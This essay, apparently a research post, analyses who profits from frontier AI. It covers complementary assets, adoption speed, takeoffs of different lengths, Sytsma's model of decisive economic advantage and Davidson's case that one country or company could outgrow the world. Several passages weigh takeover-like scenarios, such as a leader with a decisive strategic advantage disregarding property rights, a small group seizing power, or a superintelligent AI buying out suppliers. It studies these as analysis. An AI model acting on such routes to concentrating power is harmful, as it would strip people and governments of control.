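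Who profits from an invention also depends on the complementary assets needed to sell it. Some are generic, such as the machines in a running-shoe factory, which an innovator can rent from many suppliers. Others are specialised. Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair shops, and those shops had little use without the engine. If an invention is easy to copy and one company controls a specialised asset that every seller needs, that company could end up with all the profit.

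Suppose a model that costs $10 million a year to run would save an insurer $100 million. If only one developer has such a model, and only this insurer has the licence and the customers, they must bargain over the $90 million gain. If a second developer has an equally good model, competition pushes the price down towards $10 million and the insurer keeps nearly all of the gain. If there is one developer but many equally suitable insurers, the developer can sell exclusive use to the highest bidder and keep nearly all of the gain.

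A frontier model fits neither regime neatly. According to Teece, secrecy works only if a company can offer its product to the public while hiding the technology, as a developer does when it rents out its model. The closest parallel in Teece's paper is the petrochemical industry, where a licensee depends on the innovator for a catalyst it can't reverse-engineer and may lose the supply if it breaks the contract. But secrecy protects a developer only until rivals match its model, usually within months. The insurer in the example can then choose between suppliers.

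### Who owns what a frontier model needs

| Asset | Who mostly holds it | Can a leading developer get it quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Google and OpenAI for consumers, established software companies for businesses | Consumers yes, with a much better product; businesses more slowly |
| Workflow integration | Business customers and their software suppliers | Partly, because agents can write the connecting software |
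| Data from use | Developers see the requests, customers see whether the work succeeded | Only with customers' consent |
| Regulatory approval | Hospitals, drug makers, banks, licensed professionals | Only by buying or joining with a holder |
| Sales channels | Cloud companies, phone makers, software sellers | Yes, at a price |
| Capital | Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta from profits; OpenAI and Anthropic largely from investors | Yes, while investors expect growth |

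Google has more of these assets than any other frontier developer. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Alphabet, its parent company, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter. That is 1.5 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the same period. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. Cloud companies also profit from models they did not build, since Anthropic makes some of its sales through them.

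Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, extended the argument to general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which improve over time and lead to inventions in many other industries. Their pioneers typically get only a tiny fraction of the value, because most of the gains arise in industries the pioneers don't control. Teece thought AI might become such a technology, but he expected machine learning to be most profitable when companies built narrow systems for their own use, because a focused algorithm learns faster. General models have since beaten narrow ones at much of this work, which makes it easier for one developer to sell to every industry. Teece also named pioneers that kept their lead, such as Intel, which invented the microprocessor and was still a market leader more than 30 years later.

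### Two routes to a billion users

Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google can offer Gemini on Android phones and alongside its search engine, which lets it reach people who already use those products. The total doesn't show how many users chose Gemini over a rival and how many simply came across it there.

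OpenAI started without a phone operating system or search engine, yet in September it reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products. That audience is even larger than Gemini's, which is counted monthly, since a weekly count leaves out most people who use an app only once a month. Distribution evidently helps a follower catch up, but an early innovator with a good enough product can build its own. OpenAI took almost four years to do so after launching ChatGPT in November 2022. A developer that took the lead during a one-year takeoff would have much less time to build distribution if it didn't already have customers.

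Many people can use AI without using it much. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides cite a 2024 finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Use has deepened since then. Traffic from software that connects directly to Google's models rose 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At that pace, it would almost quadruple in a year.

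### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of the slow-adoption view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and adoption, in which people and companies decide to use them. They rejected fast takeoff, expecting the transformation to take decades because each process has its own speed limits and the economic effects come only with adoption.

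Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, thought it would be hard to find a middle ground between their view and the *AI 2027* scenario. Narayanan left a little more room for one in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause.

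Narayanan doubts that it would. The talk adds a fourth and slowest stage, adaptation, in which organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and kept the old belts and gears, which didn't work well. The benefits came about 40 years later, once they had redesigned the factory around power that could go wherever they needed it and changed how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI has hardly begun, even in software.

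Even if a laboratory achieved full RSI next year, a new medicine would still need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Lawyers and doctors know things that nobody has written down, and some laws forbid uses that current models can already handle. Narayanan concludes that no capability milestone will produce AI's economic value all at once, so the country that reaches one first won't automatically gain that value.

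The electricity comparison is weaker for new companies. Electrification was slow partly because converting old factories was expensive, but a new company can build its work around AI from the start. If such companies take customers from established ones, the economy can change faster than any single organisation adapts. New companies are less likely to speed up change in medicine, where they need the same trials as established ones.

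### What has happened in software

Software is the best place to look for rapid effects, because programmers adopted AI early and face few legal barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something a team can vouch for. AI has mainly sped up the writing. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which AI agents led to eight times as much code but only 30% more releases.

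Those figures are roughly what Amdahl's law predicts. Narayanan puts the writing at about a third of the work. If that third goes eight times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by 41%. Making the writing instant would raise the gain only to 50%.

Job data show at most a small effect from AI. New York State asks companies that file notices of mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. Employers may be reluctant to report AI as a reason, and they are more likely to respond to AI by hiring fewer people than by firing them. Federal Reserve economists found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would expect without AI. Patel's remark that employment data do not yet show AI doing whole jobs is about office work in general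 and is based on the Yale Budget Lab's tracker of AI and the labour market.

Few companies have rebuilt their operations around AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI they had put into use.

These results describe the models of 2025 and early 2026, so they can't show what a much better model would do. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will still do the deciding and delivering because teams must answer for what they ship. But people check the work partly because the models make mistakes. Narayanan's group measured the reliability of models released over about two years, including whether they repeat a success and whether they detect their own errors. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Developers could improve reliability in the laboratory,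 which would remove some of the delay without customers having to change their organisations.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert argues that friction also slows the research itself. He accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors, but he expects the losses from friction to grow as developers add more agents. Progress would then stay fast but look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

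Some of the benefit is lost because agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's test loss. The best researchers get many ideas to work together in one model, and a better score doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. Large numbers of agents also tend to repeat one another, and someone has to give them work. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could find good tasks for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone could for 300. People will also still decide which projects get billions of dollars of compute, and they will argue about those decisions.

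The limit on agents seems weakest where a computer can check the answer, as OpenAI showed when it assigned 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes. In *Where I stand on RSI*, published that September, Lambert (2026) wrote that he had come to appreciate how large a short-term acceleration so many agents could bring. He attributes this acceleration to using more compute, which is fairly predictable. He doubts that companies preparing to sell shares can keep devoting the same proportion of their growing compute to their own research. A fundamental breakthrough that required imagination would change his mind, and he is very unsure whether the laboratories have already made one privately.

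By October, Lambert expected AI to surpass people at engineering large GPU systems within a few years, and thought it reasonable to expect that pretraining research for today's kind of model would be automated in two or three years. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) predicts that the cost of using models will fall almost exponentially as a result. Cheaper agents would spread through the economy, while good ways to direct them and deliver them to users would be scarce. Lambert's example is Meta's Muse agent, which he thinks is valuable because of an understanding of how agents work rather than a more capable model.

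If he is right, a company could profit from self-improvement by building good products on models it didn't develop, though development could still be concentrated. In March, Lambert described two or perhaps three laboratories as an oligopoly with the best models and the means to build the next ones.

### Takeoffs of five years, one year and three months

The table tests the business case against the speed of a takeoff. It shows how much of each process would fit into a takeoff if AI did nothing to speed up the process. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to produce so much progress in one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

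| Process | Usual time | Five-year takeoff | One-year takeoff | Three-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigning factories for electricity | 40 years | 13% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Developing a medicine through clinical trials | 10–15 years | 33–50% | 7–10% | 2–3% |
| General Electric's response to the CAT scanner | 3 years | All | 33% | 8% |
| Gemini's last 350 million users | 1 year | All | All | 25% |

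Over five years, companies could carry out several large software projects, rivals with good sales networks could copy the leader's products, and governments could change some rules. Regulatory approvals and long relationships with business customers would keep most of their value, while custom software would lose much of its value because AI could write a replacement. But the leading developers would also have time to build or buy what they lacked, since OpenAI gained its audience in less than five years.

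**In a one-year takeoff**, the companies that had prepared would benefit most. A hospital that already had secure connections to its records and staff who knew how to check an AI's work could adopt each new model as it came out. A hospital that started from nothing might not be ready until the takeoff was over. Chips already in use would keep their full value, and so would existing approvals, because hardly any new approvals would arrive.

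Integration would keep its value only if it also worked with the next model. Suppose a company spends $1 million rebuilding a department around a particular model and then saves $200,000 a month. If the new arrangement lasts 18 months, the company saves $3.6 million. If a better model makes it obsolete after three months, the company saves only $600,000 and loses $400,000 on the project. In that case, it would do better to wait, or to pay only for connections that work with any model. Rapid progress could therefore delay adoption that requires companies to reorganize their work around AI.

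According to Teece, producers in young industries avoid buying specialised equipment before one design has become standard, and complementary assets matter less at that stage than finding the right design. If a takeoff kept changing what the best AI product looked like, the whole industry would stay at that stage.

**Over three months**, sales and distribution would barely affect which developer came out ahead. The leader wouldn't need new customers if it had enough money and chips, and it might not sell its newest models at all. Most people might not even notice. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares them to bystanders who can hardly tell a car passing at 200 miles an hour from one passing at 300.

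When the three months ended, the hospitals, factories and licences would still belong to their existing owners. A leader with a superhuman AI drug designer would still need patients for its trials and a company allowed to run them. With no close competitor, it could ask for a large share of the gain and play owners of similar assets against one another. Owners of scarce assets could bargain too, as long as courts and regulators continued to protect their rights. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might not have to respect those rights, in which case Teece's framework would no longer apply.

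### If agents do the integration themselves

Narayanan's timetable assumes that people do most of the adapting. Dwarkesh Patel expects capable AI to spread through companies more easily than new employees do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that companies hire all the time, even though they can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. With AI, a company could copy an AI worker it had already tested.

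Patel therefore blamed low spending on weak models. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and at the time he put the laboratories' revenue four orders of magnitude below what companies would pay for AI that could do the same work. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together earned revenue at a rate of about $108 billion a year, or about 1% of $10 trillion, which put the gap closer to two orders of magnitude. Such fast growth makes it unlikely that organisations need decades to start paying for AI, though many of these customers may have bought tools to fit the way they already work.

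In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argued in November, as he had for a year and a half, that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. A model that starts afresh each time lacks what an employee learns in six months on the job, such as which customers complain and which figures not to trust.

Businesses could adopt later models more quickly than the history of electricity suggests if AI agents can already do much of the integration. Lambert summarises the forecasts of three AI researchers on Patel's podcast. John Schulman expects an acceptable AI remote worker, able to do broad office work for a month, in about one year. Charlie O'Neill expects one in one to two years, and Beren Millidge expects a fully general one in about three. Schulman expects AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years,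 and O'Neill expects it in five to ten. If Schulman and O'Neill are right, such agents would be on sale before the fastest part of a takeoff.

Agents would not remove every delay in adoption. Suppose a bank needs 12 months to introduce an AI system, with eight spent on programming and learning how the staff work, and four on contracts and a regulator's review. Even if agents did the first part instantly, the project would still take four months. The bank could complete three such projects in a row during a one-year takeoff, but could not finish even one during a three-month takeoff.

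### Developers as competitors of their customers

A developer with agents that can do all this might open its own bank or law firm instead of selling the agents to existing ones. Teece advises innovators whose inventions are easy to copy to own the specialised complementary assets they need to succeed, because a partner may learn the technology and become a rival. Customers of AI developers face the reverse danger, that their supplier may learn their business and compete with them.

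Developers have already moved into some of their customers' markets. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, competes with independent code editors that rent OpenAI's models. According to Rijo, Google plans to put agents into its search engine and then earn money from them. This could take business from websites that depend on Google for visitors. Sometimes a general chatbot is enough to draw customers away. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Chegg, which helped students with homework, and Stack Overflow, which answered programmers' questions. Both were well known and had customers, but they laid off workers after AI reduced demand for their services.

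Other companies have kept their position in the market. In 2025, many people expected that once AI could write nearly all code, businesses would make their own software instead of buying it. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan reports that AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams, but that output has not surged as expected and it is unclear whether users have better software. Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, announced deals with both Anthropic and OpenAI in May. The laboratories got a partner that already had customers, and Intuit avoided depending on either laboratory.

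Chegg and Stack Overflow mostly sold answers, which a model can produce on its own. Intuit's customers also need their past records and someone to hold responsible if a tax return is wrong. AI developers should therefore find it easiest to enter businesses whose product is information, including share trading, mathematics and much of software. They should find it hardest to enter businesses that need a licence, a building or years of a client's files, including hospitals and most manufacturing.

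A developer with enough capital could buy its way into the second group. Private investors are already trying this on a small scale by buying dental and accounting practices and rebuilding them around AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it may be hype. How much the sellers gain would depend on competition between developers. If a bank is worth $10 billion today and $30 billion with frontier AI, and two developers have equally good models, each will keep bidding until the price is close to $30 billion, and the bank's shareholders will receive nearly all of the gain. If only one developer has such a model, it needs to offer only a little more than $10 billion.

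## When a temporary lead becomes a lasting one

If a developer uses the profits from a better model to buy a bank, it still owns the bank after rivals match the model. It could also spend the profits on chips, use the chips to deploy more AI, and earn more. Its advantage might then outlast the technical lead that created it, or keep growing while rivals copy its technology.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models how a temporary lead could become a lasting one. A leader has a *decisive economic advantage* (DEA) when economic feedback makes its advantage over a follower grow instead of fade. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, a DEA doesn't imply that the leader can force anyone to obey.

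### Two blocs and three gaps

The leader and the follower in the model are economic blocs, which could be single countries or alliances. Sytsma tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology (*x*), how widely their economies use it (*z*), and how much hardware they have to run it (*h*). These gaps determine the income gap (*y*).

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader's level is twice the follower's, and 4.6 means it is a hundred times the follower's. Doubling a gap squares the ratio between the two levels.

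Yearly change in *x* = φ + λ(x) × *x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

Yearly change in *z* = ξ + ρ × *x* + λ(z) × *z* − τ × (any excess of *z* over *h*)

Yearly change in *h* = ψ + μ × *y* + λ(h) × *h*

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λ(x) | How the technology gap changes by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
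| λ(z) | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ(h) | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology gains from wider use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How strongly higher income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

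The head start fades after three months to two years. With φ at 0.5, the leader's technology pulls ahead by 65% in a year.

The most important parameter is λ(x). If it is negative, the follower's imitation closes the technology gap. At −0.14, half of the remaining gap disappears every five years. If λ(x) is positive, the leader's better technology helps it improve faster than the follower can copy, so the gap widens by itself. Sytsma uses "intelligence explosion" to mean this widening of the gap. Two blocs that accelerated together could both go through an intelligence explosion in the usual sense without λ(x) being positive.

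If investors respond quickly, the income gap is the technology gap plus the deployment gap that the hardware can support. If they respond slowly, machines and buildings lag behind, and the income gap starts smaller. Capital earns 30% of income in the model, so a leader whose AI and workers together were ten times as productive as the follower's would at first have only five times the income (10^0.7). The income gap would widen to tenfold over many years as investment caught up, so slow investment can delay divergence but can't prevent it.

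### The deployment loop and the hardware loop

A lead can grow even when λ(x) is negative. In the *deployment loop*, the leader uses AI more widely, learns from using it, and builds better AI, which its economy then uses even more widely. Sytsma illustrates the possible outcomes with several sets of parameters. In the "stable gap" set, all three gaps close by themselves at a rate of 0.15 a year, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

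Suppose hardware is plentiful and the head start is over. The technology gap then grows if 0.2*z* is greater than 0.15*x*, so *z* must be more than 0.75 times *x*. The deployment gap grows if 0.4*x* is greater than 0.15*z*, so *z* must be less than 2.67 times *x*. At any ratio between 0.75 and 2.67, both gaps grow. With other parameters, such a ratio exists whenever

βρ > λ(x) × λ(z).

In the stable gap, the left side is 0.08 and the right side is 0.0225, so the lead would grow if hardware stayed plentiful. But deployment soon outgrows the hardware, and the leader can then learn only from the AI it has the chips to run. From that point, the lead depends on the *hardware loop*, in which higher income buys more hardware, more hardware allows more learning, and more learning raises income.

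The technology gap now grows only if *h* is more than 0.75 times *x*. The hardware gap changes by 0.05(*x* + *h*) − 0.15*h*, so it grows only if *h* is less than half of *x*. No value of *h* satisfies both conditions, and the lead fades. In general, the hardware loop makes a lead grow if

βμ > λ(x) × (λ(h) + μ).

In the stable-gap case, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015. Scarce hardware therefore stabilizes a gap between rivals that would otherwise widen.

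| Case | Deployment loop | Hardware loop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | The lead fades quickly |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | The lead fades slowly |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | The lead grows |

The name "stable gap" is a little misleading, because the equations imply that the gap closes with a half-life of about 32 years. A leader that starts with four times the follower's income would still have twice as much after 32 years. The gap looks permanent because the simulation ends after 20 years.

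In the "development flywheel", imitation is faster, with all three gaps closing at 0.2 a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. With plentiful hardware, the logarithmic gap would double every year. Scarce hardware slows this to a doubling every four and a half years, but a twofold lead still grows to fourfold in that time and to sixteenfold after nine years.

How much the leader reinvests can determine whether its lead grows. Sytsma scales the reinvestment parameter, μ, to represent annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% to 10% of GDP. In the stable-gap scenario, the gap would start to grow if μ rose from 0.05 to just over 0.064. In the flywheel scenario, a μ of only about 0.036 is enough, because the leader learns so much from each chip.

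Actual spending is much lower than either. Sytsma cites worldwide cloud infrastructure spending of about $410 billion a year in late 2025, roughly 0.4% of world GDP. At that rate, even the flywheel's lead would fade once hardware became scarce. The hardware loop therefore needs spending several times higher than in 2025, which a government might commit to if it believed economic dominance was at stake.

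How much developers learn from wider use is also unclear. Anthropic has promised not to train new models on the traffic it retains from its most capable models, which keeps β low for that data. The company can still learn which products fail and which ones customers will pay for.

### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows most of these parameters, Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and simulated 4,000 rivalries over 20 years. The runs cover head starts of three, six, 12 and 24 months, with fast and slow investment.

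| Head start and investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but not to a hundredfold | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months, fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the lead grows, but it makes a hundredfold gap more likely. If two blocs start level, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open such a gap in 20 years. That is close to the 30% annual growth in the whole world economy that Davidson (2021) calls explosive in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

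Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λ(x). The hardware loop produced another 80 of these gaps, and the deployment loop alone produced two. The deployment loop is rarely the sole cause because hardware usually becomes scarce before the gap gets that large. Sytsma's shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took three years.

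Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the expansion of its infrastructure. In "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platform access.

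| Strongest version of the policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap in an explosion, it delayed the gap by 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, but even at the earliest trigger points, strong denial succeeded in only about 25% of explosions.

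Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength, which fits the cases with an explosion better than those without one. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well at all the early trigger points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded in 93% of cases, compared with 30% for weak denial. A follower facing the hardware loop might therefore do better to prepare a strong response than to rush a weak one.

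The follower would also need to control something the leader can't do without, such as a mineral or a machine. The United States currently leads in AI and controls the export of the most advanced chips, so the country best placed to carry out full-stack denial is also the one that would be its target in the model.

### How much the assumptions decide

The finding that leads usually grow follows largely from the range chosen for λ(x). Sytsma sampled it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5% of runs. All of those runs diverged, whatever the other parameters were, because nothing else in the sampled ranges could offset a self-reinforcing technology gap. In the remaining runs, more than half of the leads faded.

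The hundredfold gaps depend on λ(x) in the same way, occurring in about 78% of runs where it is positive and 5% of runs where it is negative. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology (a positive λ(x)) a one-in-five chance would expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time, compared with 51% in Sytsma's sample. Sytsma uses the ranges to explore possibilities and says the results are not forecasts, so the percentages of runs don't estimate real-world probabilities.

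The upper limit of 0.50 is hard to justify. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's work, in which software efficiency doubles about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Automated research makes this four times as fast, which adds 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after others imitate the leader. Multiplying 4.2 by these two fractions gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.50.

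But this calculation gives a fixed amount by which the gap grows each year while only the leader has automated research, whereas the equation multiplies λ(x) by the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader is already about 2.7 times ahead. Under the calculation, if the follower automated its research a year after the leader, the speed-up would multiply the technology lead by about 1.7 and then stop adding to it. Under the equation, with λ(x) held at 0.50, a bloc that started 10% ahead would have technology more than a million times better than the follower's after ten years.

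Such numbers are possible because the equations set no upper limit. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

The other end of the range, −0.30, may understate how fast imitation closes a gap. Sytsma bases it on studies of how quickly research loses its value, which usually assume 15% a year, and allows for up to twice that. At that rate, imitation takes 2.3 years to halve a gap, but AI developers seem to copy one another much faster. In the earlier example of a follower seven months behind, the catch-up rate *k*, which plays the same role as −λ(x), was 0.875 if half of the follower's progress was its own and 1.75 if all of it depended on the leader.

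At a rate of 0.875, the flywheel's hardware loop barely keeps the lead growing (0.09 against 0.0875), and at 1.75 the lead fades. These rates come from an illustration about AI models. A whole economy's technology probably spreads more slowly, and the rates would also fall if the leader stopped releasing its models. But they suggest that ordinary imitation could outweigh even the strongest loop Sytsma describes, as long as followers can see and use what the leader has.

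The intervention results also follow closely from the inputs. Strong denial lowers λ(x) by 0.06. Positive values of λ(x) are spread evenly up to 0.50, so the policy could make λ(x) negative in only about 12% of those cases, which nearly matches its success rate. The simulations therefore show that a policy with a small effect on the leader's research usually can't stop an explosion, though one with a much larger effect might.

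Sytsma counts a run as a DEA if the lead is growing at all, so some DEAs are small. In the runs where the gap stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. Many countries have neighbours that are 30% richer. An advantage of that size would be decisive only if it kept growing for decades more, during which policies and technologies would also change.

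### If people remain necessary

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. A bloc with 10 AI workers per person then has 11 units of labour per person, and a bloc with 100 has 101, so a bloc keeps gaining from wider deployment.

The benefit would be much smaller if some work still needed people. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour were 0.5, meaning that neither could easily replace the other. In the formula Sytsma uses for imperfect substitution, going from ten AI workers per person to 100 would then raise effective labour by only 9%. The deployment gap could never add much to the income gap, however many chips the leader bought. Sytsma finds that imperfect substitution doesn't rule out a DEA, but the argument relies on AI eventually becoming the main source of labour, which requires an elasticity above 1.

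Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are well below 1. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell agrees that this was true in the past. Extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them, so as owners accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Trammell expects this to stop once robots and AI can do all the work, because each additional robot will then remain useful.

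That would also remove one of the main ways poor countries have caught up. Better equipment could quickly make their workers more productive, but full automation would make those workers economically unimportant. Countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. The past estimates are therefore strong evidence about a partly automated economy but weak evidence about a fully automated one. During a fast takeoff, software would probably be fully automated well before construction or nursing, so the economy as a whole could remain partly automated for years.

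### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson argues for a similar possibility on different grounds in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). For most of history, a richer society could support more people, who produced more and had more ideas. This cycle ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI and robots could restart it, because a country could spend its output on building more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger.

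In Davidson's simple version, the growth rate is proportional to output, which gives

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the speed. Suppose a leader produces 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while the rest of the world produces 40% and grows at 4%. The leader's share rises to 69% after ten years, 86% after 15 and 98% after 16 and a half. Under ordinary exponential growth at the same rate for both, it would have stayed at 60%.

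Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect growth to accelerate like this. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and finds most unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted.

Trade among other countries could also prevent a lasting lead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world had the same technology and its countries traded with one another, they would together be the larger economy and would grow faster. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output before it can keep outgrowing everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could pass that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise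 would take the American share to about 70%. (The share itself can't rise eightfold from 25%, but multiplying the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight gives 73%.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

Sytsma's model has no such threshold because it omits trade between the blocs and tracks only the ratios between them. A small country with a technical lead could reach a DEA in that model, while in Davidson's model a larger trading bloc with the same technology would overtake it.

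No country could easily cut itself off from trade. Chip production depends on firms in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still keep its share of world output, and it could recover quickly if its economy doubled every year or faster. It could also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better terms, or separate gradually.

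Another objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25, so cautious partners might refuse to begin. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

### Copying during an industrial explosion

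Davidson takes imitation most seriously. Besides copying the AI itself, followers can buy a robot and take it apart. American companies would also want to sell abroad, because their AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. A superintelligent system might show German workers how to build advanced robots in an existing German factory, and Germany would then have those robots. If several AI companies competed for the work, the factory's owners could keep most of the gain.

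To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that enrich its own companies. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, most plausibly by an alliance that extended today's export controls against authoritarian countries, or by a small group that had seized power. Britain tried and failed to keep its industrial machinery to itself.

Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong. He argued that if AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, the leader would make 50 years of ordinary progress in six months, while people elsewhere would still take apart its products at human speed. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention. The two turned out to be making different assumptions about the followers. Kokotajlo assumed they had no comparable AI, while Davidson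 assumed they could rent the leader's AI or use a slightly older one from a rival.

Suppose human engineers would need two years to copy a robot, and the leader's AI makes its engineers 100 times faster. A follower whose AI makes its engineers only ten times faster would need about ten weeks to copy the robot. The leader would make 20 years of progress at the old pace in that time, so the follower would always be building obsolete robots. If the follower could rent AI as good as the leader's, it would need only about a week, during which the leader would make two years of progress, and the follower would stay reasonably close.

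Kokotajlo expects the leader to keep its best AI, sell its second-best, and refuse customers who might become rivals. Davidson answers that competition between two equally advanced developers would make this difficult. ASML could also wait six months and work with whichever developer came second, which gives it a strong bargaining position. Foreign governments could tax the factories on their territory. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI could get around ASML, for example by buying the company or paying its suppliers to switch sides.

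They also disagree about what happens after software stops improving rapidly. Followers would then get AI as good as the leader's, as in the earlier example of a ceiling. Followers could catch up if factories and robots still had many years of growth ahead, but they might not if the leader already owned more than half of the useful machinery. Davidson came to think the leader's chances were better than the original essay suggested, but he was still less confident than Kokotajlo that the lead would last.

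### One company, and the race to build factories

Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company would be better coordinated than a country and could refuse any sale that helped its rivals. But it would need a monopoly on frontier AI and would have to turn that monopoly into physical capital before another developer caught up.

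The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If a company acquired $1 trillion and its factories and robots could double every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson estimated that they would double once a year in the period just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need a lead of almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. Davidson later decided that the estimate should account for the better robots the company's AI could design by the end of a software explosion. The calculation still assumes that the rest of the world builds nothing in the meantime.

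The country that leads in AI might not grow the fastest. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that authoritarian countries could have an advantage if they reinvested more of their output. Suppose machines do all the work and each dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year. A country that reinvests half of its output then grows by 20% a year, while one that reinvests a quarter grows by 10%. The first country would overtake an economy twice its size in about eight years if its technology were equally good.

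### Seizing what nobody owns

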